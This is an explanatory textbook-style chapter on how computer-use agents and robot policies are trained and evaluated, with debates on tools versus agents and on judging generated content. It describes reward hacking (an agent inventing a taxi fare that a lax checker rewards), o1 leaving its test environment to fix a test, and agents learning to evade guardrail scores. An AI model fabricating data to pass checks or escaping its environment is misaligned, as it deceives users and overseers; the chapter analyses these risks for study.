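| Click | A call to click at (870, 120) | Reads the two numbers and sends a mouse click to the browser |
| Result | Nothing | Waits for the page to load and captures the empty form |
| Memory | After several more steps, a note that the 240-euro invoice is on the form | Keeps the note and removes the oldest screenshots |
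| Question | A call that asks the employee, "Is the taxi fare 18 or 81 euros?" | Pauses the run, sends the question and adds the answer, 18, to the history |
| Submission | A call to click at (640, 880), where the "Submit" button is | Sends the click and captures the confirmation page |
| End | A call that declares the task finished | Ends the run |

The model outputs only text. It has no direct connection to the portal, and only the next screenshot shows what its click did. If "Delete draft" were at (540, 880), one wrong digit in the coordinates would delete the claim instead of submitting it. *CODA* (2025), whose agent writes its actions as short scripts, also stresses that coordinates must be precise.

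The first click opens a form and the final click requests money, but both are the same kind of output. A harness that should treat them differently, for example by pausing before a payment, needs a way to tell them apart. A program can do this easily when the tool is a function named "submit claim", but identifying the purpose of a click at (640, 880) requires reading the screen.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

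A model trained mostly on text from the web can describe how to file an expense claim, but it has seen few records of exactly where people clicked while doing so. Engineers first address this by imitation. People carry out tasks while a program records their screens and actions, and the model learns to predict each recorded action:

loss = −average of log π(a_t | h_t, I)

The agent learns actions with the same cross-entropy loss used for ordinary text. The Qwen team collected recordings of people working on personalised desktops and in professional software, such as technical drawing programs. They didn't write down their thinking at every step, so the team had a model compose reasoning to fit each recorded action. The agent therefore learns from explanations that fit what the people did but may not be their actual reasons.

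Policies trained by imitation suffer from compounding errors and can at best match their demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π∗0.6*, a robotics paper from the company Physical Intelligence. For example, people who know a portal seldom open the wrong form, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to leave one. An agent that opens the wrong form reaches screens unlike those it trained on, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

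### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning lets the agent attempt tasks itself. Training then tries to maximise the average reward of the trajectories that the agent produces:

J(π) = average of R(trajectory), over trajectories produced by π

Reinforcement learning usually differs from imitation in two ways. The training data depend on the model, as they did with the retrained recommender in the previous section, and nobody supplies the right action at each step, because the reward depends only on how the attempt turns out. Some methods differ only in the second way, because they train on trajectories prepared in advance. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) contrasts this with training in which the agent acts live over many steps and has to deal with the results of its earlier choices.

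The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks for live training. Each has a starting state that the team can recreate and a program that inspects the final state. In some tasks, a simulated user has information that the agent needs and reveals it only if the agent asks. Asking raises the agent's reward only when the answer leads to a correct result. To collect enough attempts, the team used nearly 100,000 virtual processors, which could run tens of thousands of desktops at once.

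The agent makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt i gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts at a claim succeed, earning a reward of 1, and six fail, earning 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens from the successful attempts more likely and those from the failed attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these advantages. If all eight attempts had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The Qwen team therefore gave the agent eight trial attempts at each task and kept only the tasks on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

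Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when one bad click makes an attempt fail, dozens of sensible clicks get the same advantage as the bad one. This should largely even out over many attempts, since sensible clicks also appear in the successful ones. But each attempt provides little information, which helps explain why the method needs so many.

In the last round of training, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770, but the score fell to 0.762 by the end of the run. The team used these same tasks to pick the best version, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But the team had also used models from earlier rounds to improve the imitation data, so the 0.734 may already include some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

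### Why a flawed reward can be exploited

Imitation makes an action more likely only if it appears in the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce anything the model tries that scores well. If the program that checks the final state accepts something its designers didn't want, the agent can learn to produce it.

Suppose the checking program for the taxi claim confirms only that the portal lists a submitted claim with a fare filled in. On one of eight attempts, the model can't read the receipt, invents a fare of 25 euros and submits the claim. On the other seven, it asks about the fare but runs out of steps before it submits. The attempt with the invented fare gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the successful attempt's advantage is 2.65. That is more than either success got in the earlier example, because a success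 gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group succeed. The calculation doesn't distinguish an honest success from one that exploits a gap in the check.

Training can reinforce the unwanted behaviour if the model produces it even occasionally, whether or not the model intends to cheat. Imitating a recording of a careful employee, by contrast, wouldn't make invented fares more likely, because the recording would contain none.

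Developers can reduce the problem by improving the check. The Qwen team compared its tasks with reference results and with agents' attempts, and removed those that were ambiguous, impossible or poorly checked. Developers also commonly penalise the new policy for moving too far from a reference policy, as Amin and colleagues describe. The penalty slows the drift towards an exploit, but it also slows the learning of good behaviour that the reference policy lacks.

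A robot's behaviour can closely follow the definition of success used to train it. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues had a robot fold an orange T-shirt and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar ended up facing up. Training with this stricter rule was particularly effective at removing collar-down folds and took relatively little data.

### From clicks to robot movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, generated movements as tokens, the same way it generated text. It divided the range of each dimension of movement, such as how far to move the gripper forwards, into 256 bins and represented each bin with one token. If that range were 20 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres.

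This let engineers reuse a language model and its training loss almost unchanged, but generating one token at a time is slow for fast, detailed movements. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, has 14 dimensions to control. At 50 commands per second, it would need 700 tokens every second. One method, FAST, compresses sequences of movements into fewer tokens.

Physical Intelligence took another approach with π0, which generates movements as continuous numbers by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the process as starting from random noise and gradually turning it into an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In training, a program mixes a recorded chunk a with noise ξ, and the network v learns the direction from the recorded chunk to the noise:

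x_t = t · ξ + (1 − t) · a

loss = average of ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (ξ − a)‖²

Here o is what the robot observes, and t runs from 0 for the recorded movement to 1 for pure noise. Suppose the recorded value for one joint is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0. Halfway between them, x_t is 0.6, and the network should output 0.8, the noise minus the recorded value. To generate a movement, the program starts at the noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate multiplied by the step size. With five steps of size 0.2 and a correct estimate each time, the value goes from 1.0 to 0.84, 0.68, 0.52, 0.36 and finally 0.2.

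The program takes several steps for the same reason an image generator does. Some demonstrators might reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, and a single step would produce the average of the two paths, which would knock over the cup.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses five such steps to generate a chunk of 50 movements, enough for one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before switching to a new chunk based on newer camera images. This limits how long it acts on an outdated view.

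### How well robots perform

Amin and colleagues trained their model, π∗0.6, partly on its own attempts. A robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds and a large penalty if it fails. A second network, the value function, estimates the total reward still to come. Before rescaling, a value of −1,000 means success is about 1,000 steps away.

Suppose the value rises from −1,000 to −900 over a 50-step stretch. The robot has got 100 steps closer in 50 steps, so the stretch has an advantage of 50. If the value had risen only to −980, the advantage would be −30. During training, each example comes with the words "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive version. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without copying them. People can also take over during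 an attempt to show it how to recover.

The resulting robots succeeded more than 90% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, making a double espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. They had 200 seconds for a garment or an espresso and 600 seconds for a box, and human raters judged the results. The robots succeeded less often at folding varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For varied laundry and espresso, training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

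Each of those robots ran a version of the model tuned for its task. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a single model with no such tuning, matched the tuned versions. They also tested it with sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. It followed many more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also folded shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

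These results come from the company that makes the models. An outside test, under different conditions, was much harder. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which uses 100 simulated household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Robots were allowed 1.5 times the average time people took when controlling the robot remotely. The entry came ninth and completed 27.3% of the tasks in full.

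The gap may exist because one model had to learn 100 tasks from demonstrations, whereas each π∗0.6 robot practised a single task repeatedly. This is a more likely explanation than task length alone, since the challenge's human demonstrations averaged about six minutes, less than the time limit for assembling a box. The challenge is also a simulation, so its scores don't directly predict how a robot would do in a real home.

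For 14 tasks, the team's score came from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the robot by calling tools to observe the scene and move the arms. Its average score was 0.639, where 1 means that every task was complete and unfinished tasks earn partial credit. The team's vision-language-action model scored 0.108 on the same tasks. Larchenko and colleagues chose these tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the scores aren't a fair test of which approach is better overall. Still, Astra's results show that a model can sometimes control a robot through the same kind of tool calls it uses to operate a computer.

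### Errors in long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 74% of 30-step tasks (0.99³⁰) but only 5% of 300-step tasks (0.99³⁰⁰). To complete half of the 300-step tasks, it would need to get 99.77% of steps right.

Current tasks can be this long. Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer workflows. At 99% reliability per turn, the formula predicts that it would finish 11% of the tasks. It finished 18.5%, which corresponds to 99.2% reliability per turn. But that figure depends on what counts as a turn. GPT-5.5 averaged 84 turns on the same test, partly because it can take several actions in one turn, so the two models' reliability per turn isn't comparable.

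The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. All three assumptions are doubtful. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors cluster at a few risky moments and that many other steps are routine. Suppose a 300-step task has ten risky steps at 90% reliability and 290 routine ones at 99.99%. The agent succeeds 34% of the time, and adding 300 routine steps lowers that only to 33%. If every step instead had the same average reliability, adding 300 steps would lower the success rate from 36% to 13%. In this example, the number of risky steps matters much more than the length of the task.

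Repairs can matter even more. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting harm. Its chance of success becomes:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

For a 300-step task at 99% reliability per step, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 5% to 22%. Repairing 80% raises it to 55%, and repairing 90% raises it to 74%, the same as for a 30-step task with no repairs. This calculation ignores the time that repairs take, but it shows why reliability per step isn't enough to predict performance on long tasks.

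There is some evidence that agents can recover from errors. The Qwen team's human recordings include people correcting their own errors, and Amin and colleagues train their robots partly on corrections by human operators. Wei and colleagues had a small model do most of the work and handed control to a larger one when a monitor detected that the small model was stuck, or when a check of its progress failed. This achieved success rates similar to using the large model throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost. Switching to another model therefore saved at least some runs that had gone wrong.

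Other evidence suggests that agents often fail to recover by themselves. Wei and colleagues found that failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones for one model and 2.5 times as long for another. The failed runs also contained many more repeated actions, as if the agent kept clicking a button that didn't work. Some of the extra length may be because harder tasks take longer, but that doesn't explain the repetition as easily. In a sizeable share of failures, the agent declared the task finished, apparently without noticing that anything was wrong. Both models were small, and larger ones may do better.

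Even successful repairs take time, and most of the failures that Amin and colleagues saw in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of it. Some errors can't be repaired, however quickly the agent notices them. The submitter can correct a wrong date while the form is open, but once it has submitted the claim, it may need someone in the finance office to cancel the claim. None of these studies measures r, which probably varies a lot between tasks, so a success rate on short tasks is a poor basis for predicting success on long ones.

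### Agents in use in late 2026

Always-on assistants reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. They use the same loop as the submitter, but a schedule or a new e-mail can start a run without the user asking. Meta's Muse can send e-mails, book holidays and wait on hold. It had 11 million downloads in the United States and Canada between its launch in September and its release in Britain in November, according to The Week's *Muse*. OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September, run on their own computers in the cloud and work across a user's apps, but need consent for sensitive steps such as permanently deleting data, as Business Standard reports in *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Since November, a dot can also operate several of the user's own computers. In one of OpenAI's examples, listed by ETV Bharat, it clicks through a new app on one of them and reports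 where it breaks. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which opened to a waiting list of American subscribers in October, has a cloud computer with its own browser and can check the user's e-mail and calendar every few hours. It is for professionals and small businesses, and The Indian Express, in *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, describes it as less capable than Muse or dots at personal tasks such as booking reservations.

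## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Some people see generative and agentic systems as a break with earlier AI, and others see them as more of the same. The argument for a break has four premises, which the expense systems illustrate:

1. The designers of earlier systems listed the possible outputs in advance, such as pay, review and refuse.
2. Nobody can list the possible outputs of a generative system.
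3. When software executes such outputs, they can have effects that nobody listed.
4. The safeguards on earlier systems depended on the list, because someone could decide beforehand what each output should lead to.

If all four premises are true, the old safeguards aren't enough for a system like the submitter. The second is hard to dispute, but earlier AI included much more than fraud scorers, and some of it fits the other premises badly.

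### Translators, planners and AlphaGo

Long before chatbots, machine translation systems produced sentences that nobody had listed in advance. People could manage without a list because they could check a translation against the original, and because a translation usually had no effect until someone read it. A mistranslated manual could still lead a nurse to give ten times the right dose, but only if she followed it. The first premise is therefore false of these systems, and the third is true only when someone acts on the text.

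Planners are a harder case because a machine may carry out their plans without review. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, too many to list. But the designers also give the planner a description of what each action does. If a warehouse planner has a rule that two robots must never be in the same aisle, it can use these descriptions to reject any plan that breaks the rule, including plans nobody has thought of. This safeguard requires a list of actions with known effects.

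A language model also builds its output from a list of tokens, its vocabulary, but a token has no fixed effect. The digit 8 might be part of a taxi fare, a telephone number or a command that deletes a folder. The first premise is easier to defend as the claim that designers of earlier systems knew what each basic action would do. Tool calls can partly restore this knowledge. A function that submits a claim has one known effect, but a function that sends any e-mail or runs any command could have almost any effect.

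AlphaGo placed stones on a board with 361 points, and the effect of placing a stone was well understood. Yet Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that its networks explored tactics and positions that never appeared in the human games they first learned from. Familiar actions can therefore combine to produce results nobody foresaw. This was harmless in AlphaGo's case because its moves had no effect outside the game, so the worst possible result was a loss.

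The fourth premise also overstates how well the old safeguards worked. A trading program can do little more than buy and sell, but many orders in quick succession can ruin a firm. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm, as an example of how losses can mount before people work out what has gone wrong.

### Whether only the combination is new

A sceptic can reply that open output, action and generality each existed before, and that only their combination is new. The table shows what limited the harm in each case.

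| System | Open output | Acts without approval | Many kinds of task | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Yes | No | No | A reader, who could consult the original |
| Warehouse planner | Yes, within a description of its actions | Yes | No | Known effects of each action |
| AlphaGo | Yes, as a sequence of moves | Only on the board | No | A closed game |
| Chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | A reader |
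| General computer-use agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whatever limits its operator sets |

The sceptic is right that agents have a long history, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise place today's agents in a line that includes reinforcement-learning systems and driverless cars. But a new combination of features can still matter, because a general agent with a browser and a bank login has none of the protections those other systems have unless someone adds them.

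The features differ by degree, but a gradual change in one can make a particular method of checking stop working altogether, so the safeguards can differ in kind. For example, if an agent has five functions with known effects, its operator can reason about every plan in advance. This is no longer possible once the agent can run any command.

### The argument that it only predicts

A language model's network has the form of a classifier and learns to predict the next token, while separate programs sample the tokens and run the commands. According to the argument for continuity, an agent is therefore a predictor with extra software attached, and the fraud scorer was a predictor too.

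One objection is that training on outcomes changes what the network is optimised for. AlphaGo's network first learned to predict human moves, and further training then rewarded it for winning. These goals can conflict. Suppose that in some position, experts play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A wins half of the games and B wins 60%. The best predictor gives A a probability of 0.9 and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.33. If it chooses moves with those probabilities, it wins 51% of the time. Training on wins might raise the probability of B to 0.99. The network would then win 59.9% of the time, but its loss in predicting expert moves would rise to 4.15. It would still output a probability for each move, but those probabilities would no longer be good forecasts of what experts play.

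Defenders of continuity can answer that most of the network's knowledge may still come from prediction, but even if it does, that doesn't make the trained network a predictor of anything in particular. Their argument works better for models with no outcome training, though it still overlooks a difference in what the predictions can be used for. The fraud scorer predicts a label, which can't be used to commit fraud. A language model predicts what a person would write next, and sampling from that prediction produces the writing itself. If the text so far is half of a fraudulent claim, an accurate predictor will tend to complete it.

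### How predicting text can require a model of its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text well sometimes requires a model to infer what the text's author believes and wants. He demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both. Each article has a single author, who is not identified.

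The calculation is simple if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything picks from A half of the time, so after k statements from A and none from B:

P(author believes only A) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ)

This is 0.67 after one statement and 0.97 after five, so the next statement comes from A with probability 0.83 and 0.98 respectively. A model that ignored the author would always predict 0.5, so reducing the loss pushes the network towards inferring who is writing.

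Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting state to the average for articles by A authors, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time. The second result matters more because it shows that the network uses this information when it writes.

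Real models give similar but weaker evidence. Andreas reviews an experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever (2017), who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive, and fixing its value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

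Andreas thinks language models sometimes have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's planner does, but he doesn't conclude that the network is an agent. The encyclopedia model contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it has no consistent beliefs of its own, though it can act like an author who has some. The language models of 2022, when he was writing, also lacked much of what a planner has, such as long-term memory and the ability to search through as many options as a problem needs. Current agents get some of this from their harness and from the reasoning they write out, so his evidence probably understates how close a predictor can come to being an agent.

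### Simulators and role-play

Before language models, people who worried about advanced AI mostly imagined three designs. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, an agent pursues a goal without further human intervention, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle answers questions. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, argued that models like GPT are simulators rather than any of these, and that they can produce an agent, a genie or an oracle as a character, depending on the text they continue.

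*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the network together with the program that draws tokens from it, from the simulacra, the characters it produces. A character can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none. At the start, the simulator's text fits many possible characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

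Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick one at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a piano the first time and a wardrobe the second. Both objects fit all the answers, but the change would be hard to explain if the chatbot had chosen one at the start. They note that the chatbot could easily fix this by writing the object down in a hidden note. An agent's harness often keeps notes of this kind, so an agent may commit to a plan even if the network alone never would.

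On the simulator account, both sides can be partly right. The network can be a predictor while a character it produces behaves as an agent, much as an author can write a murderer's lines without wanting anyone dead. Unlike a character in a novel, however, the network's character can send e-mails, and someone it defrauds loses real money even if the fraudster was only a character. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot".

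Shanahan and colleagues' account also covers only base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. This is a serious limit because the agents in the previous section had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Shanahan and colleagues say may blur the line between simulator and character. If training rewards one character in every task, "it could have played someone else" becomes a less useful description of what the system does.

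### Whether AI should advise or act

The dispute over tools and agents began before there were language models that could be either. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), was assessing a charity that worked on the risks of AI, and he thought it had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described the two designs as programs with the same first step:

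- **Tool:** calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data, then summarise the calculation for the user.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data, then carry out that action.

Karnofsky expected that programmers could run the calculation step without the action step in advanced AI, as they could in most software. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, since neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

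Critics objected to this proposal on several grounds. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, treated the proposed tool as a kind of oracle that makes plans. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is one of the user's resources. If someone asks for the cheapest way to file a thousand claims, the best plan may be to let the AI file them.

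Gwern's 2016 essay argues more broadly that agents will outcompete tools, partly because waiting for a person slows tools down. Suppose a clerk spends two minutes checking a claim that took two minutes to draft. Even an AI that drafts instantly can only halve the total time. Once drafting takes one second, the clerk accounts for 99% of the time, and removing her makes the process 121 times faster. The faster the AI gets, the larger the factor by which a person slows the process. People may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, Gwern reports, players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

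Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only give advice, so the best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Agents can also collect the data they need. A robot arm that moved at random would probably never grip anything, so a dataset of its movements would contain no successes to learn from. An agent can instead try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

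The first of these points is true almost by definition, but "at least as well" refers only to whatever the designers measure, and an agent that scores higher may do more damage that they don't measure. Karnofsky had also considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, and thought the answer was security measures to stop them. Both he and Gwern could be right, because Karnofsky was arguing mainly that tools are possible and safer, while Gwern was arguing that people won't stick to them. The assistants that reached the public in 2026 support Gwern's view about demand, although language models got much of their knowledge from text that people had already written, without acting.

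Karnofsky's separation still partly applies to current agents, since a programmer could have the harness display the model's commands instead of executing them. But the model doesn't normally show a scored list of alternatives, as Google Maps does. Each command also depends on the result of the previous one, so on a task with 200 turns, the user would have to read and carry out 200 commands. Gwern adds, citing Stuart Armstrong, that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to the reader.

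### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of AI that doesn't act. They worry that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. As an alternative, they propose "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty. Unlike a language model, it wouldn't learn by imitating people, which should make it less likely to pick up the goals of the characters it models.

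Scientist AI has two main proposed uses. It could help researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and it could act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. The older objections mostly apply to the first use. A company that needs work done may still prefer a system that does it, and a researcher who asks for a plan may get one that involves an agent. As a guardrail, Scientist AI doesn't have to compete with agents, because it's useful only if they exist.

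A guardrail would also work much like the fraud scorer. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and compare that estimate with a threshold, so designers could again list its possible outputs. The estimate would be harder to make, however. A fraud scorer learns from thousands of labelled claims, but an agent can propose commands that resemble nothing in any record of past harm. An agent trained against the guardrail might also learn which harmful commands get low scores. Whether the proposal succeeds therefore depends on how well a system can predict the effects of actions without ever having acted.

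### Normal technology or something that acts

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats predictive and generative AI as different technologies that fail for different reasons, but it doesn't clearly support either side of this debate. Predictive AI often disappoints because people's futures, such as whether someone will commit a crime, are hard to predict with any method. Generative AI can do far more of what its sellers claim, but it is unreliable and easy to misuse.

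In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress continuity instead. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species, and they offer "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Much of their case rests on how slowly inventions spread. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes new methods (such as language models), products built on them (such as code editors), early adoption and wider adaptation. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

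*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this argument moves too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies". The objection is logically sound. Electricity spread slowly, but another technology could spread slowly and still be very different. An AI agent can choose some of its actions, for example, which an electric motor can't. The argument's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. A review on the legal site Jotwell says that it doesn't extend to laws about harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

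Others see agency as the decisive change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't keep AI docile just by wanting it to be, because systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *AGI isn't just a technology* accepts that agency is a spectrum that includes even chess programs, but argues that there is a huge difference between a system that kills someone by accident and one that decides to and makes a plan. Someone can therefore hold that agency varies by degree and that enough of it makes a decisive difference.

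These examples show that a system can find a route its designers didn't intend, which a fraud scorer can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask how quickly such systems will take over important work, which the examples don't show. History is a less reliable guide to that question for computer-use agents, because factories had to buy new machines to use electric motors, whereas an agent can work through the expense portal a company already has. That could speed up adoption a great deal, unless the company still needs a clerk to check every claim.

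## Judging generated content

A clerk who checks every claim needs a standard to check it against. The fraud scorer's outputs have recorded labels, but the drafter's don't, and a draft that differs from the one on file may be just as good. A draft can also be accurate but rude, or polite but confusing, and a single verdict of right or wrong wouldn't show the problem. A false draft can also read well, since "The taxi cost 81 euros" is as fluent as "The taxi cost 18 euros".

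### Overlap with a reference

One early solution was to have a person write a reference text and measure how closely the output matched it. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts short runs of words. If pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, then:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

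BLEU, which measures how much a draft's wording overlaps with a reference, can score a wrong draft above a correct one. Suppose a clerk's reference is "taxi from the station to the hotel 18 euros". A draft that wrongly replaces 18 with 81 still matches 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 word pairs, 5 of 7 three-word sequences and 4 of 6 four-word sequences, so its BLEU is 0.75. The draft "18 euros for a cab from the station to the hotel" is correct but gets only 0.52. Overlap is more useful for translation, where good outputs vary less. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues consider BLEU and similar measures ineffective for open-ended questions (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

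For images, the usual measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It doesn't need a reference for each picture. A pre-trained classifier turns every real and generated picture into an embedding, and a program compares the two groups by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. When each picture is represented by one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If both groups have a mean of 5 but the real pictures have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones 0.5, the FID is 2.25 because the generated pictures are less varied. FID measures a large group of pictures as a whole, so it can't identify a bad one. A set of copied training images would also score very well, which is the same problem Marion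 and Wu found when they compared groups of pictures.

### Asking people which output they prefer

People often find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to score either one. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by Zheng and colleagues, a user puts the same question to two anonymous models, votes for one of the replies, and then sees the models' names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

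The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into a rating R for each system. On the scale that chess players use for Elo ratings, it is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%. Bradley-Terry fits all the ratings to all the votes at once. Elo's method instead adjusts the two systems' ratings after each vote, by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a constant of 32, a favourite with a 64% chance of winning gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

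Small differences take many votes to detect. A 10-point lead means a win rate of 51.4%, and it takes about 4,800 votes for that to be two standard errors above 50%. The model also gives each system a single score, so it can't represent voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they value different things in each pair. Voters can also respond only to what they can see, so without the taxi receipt they have no reason to prefer 18 euros to 81.

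### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric makes the dimensions of quality explicit. The grader gives each criterion a score s, and the total is the weighted average:

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Graders use this method in health care, where experts write the criteria, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes.

A rubric's criteria and weights can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a rubric for expense claims might give 3 points for correct amounts, 3 for completeness, 2 for layout and 2 for tone. If a taxi receipt is illegible, a draft that leaves the fare blank and asks the employee about it loses the points for completeness and gets 7 out of 10. A draft that invents a fare also gets 7 if the grader knows the fare is false, but gets 10 if the grader doesn't, so inventing a fare never scores lower than asking about it.

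### How often model judges agree with people

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. It can compare two answers, score a single answer, or compare an answer with a reference. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge with 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

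On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%.

GPT-4's higher figure doesn't mean it judged better than people. If each person independently picked the majority's favourite 89% of the time, two people would agree about 80% of the time, but a judge that always picked the favourite would agree with each of them 89% of the time. The average also includes many easy comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. Developers often need a judge for close cases, such as comparing a new version with the last one.

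Agreement on preferences also doesn't guarantee that a judge can recognise a correct answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this with pairs of answers, one objectively right and one wrong. A judge built on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the original GPT-4, picked the right answer only 56.57% of the time, slightly better than chance. Consistency isn't enough either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

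### Position, length and familiar style

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of answers to a judge model in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

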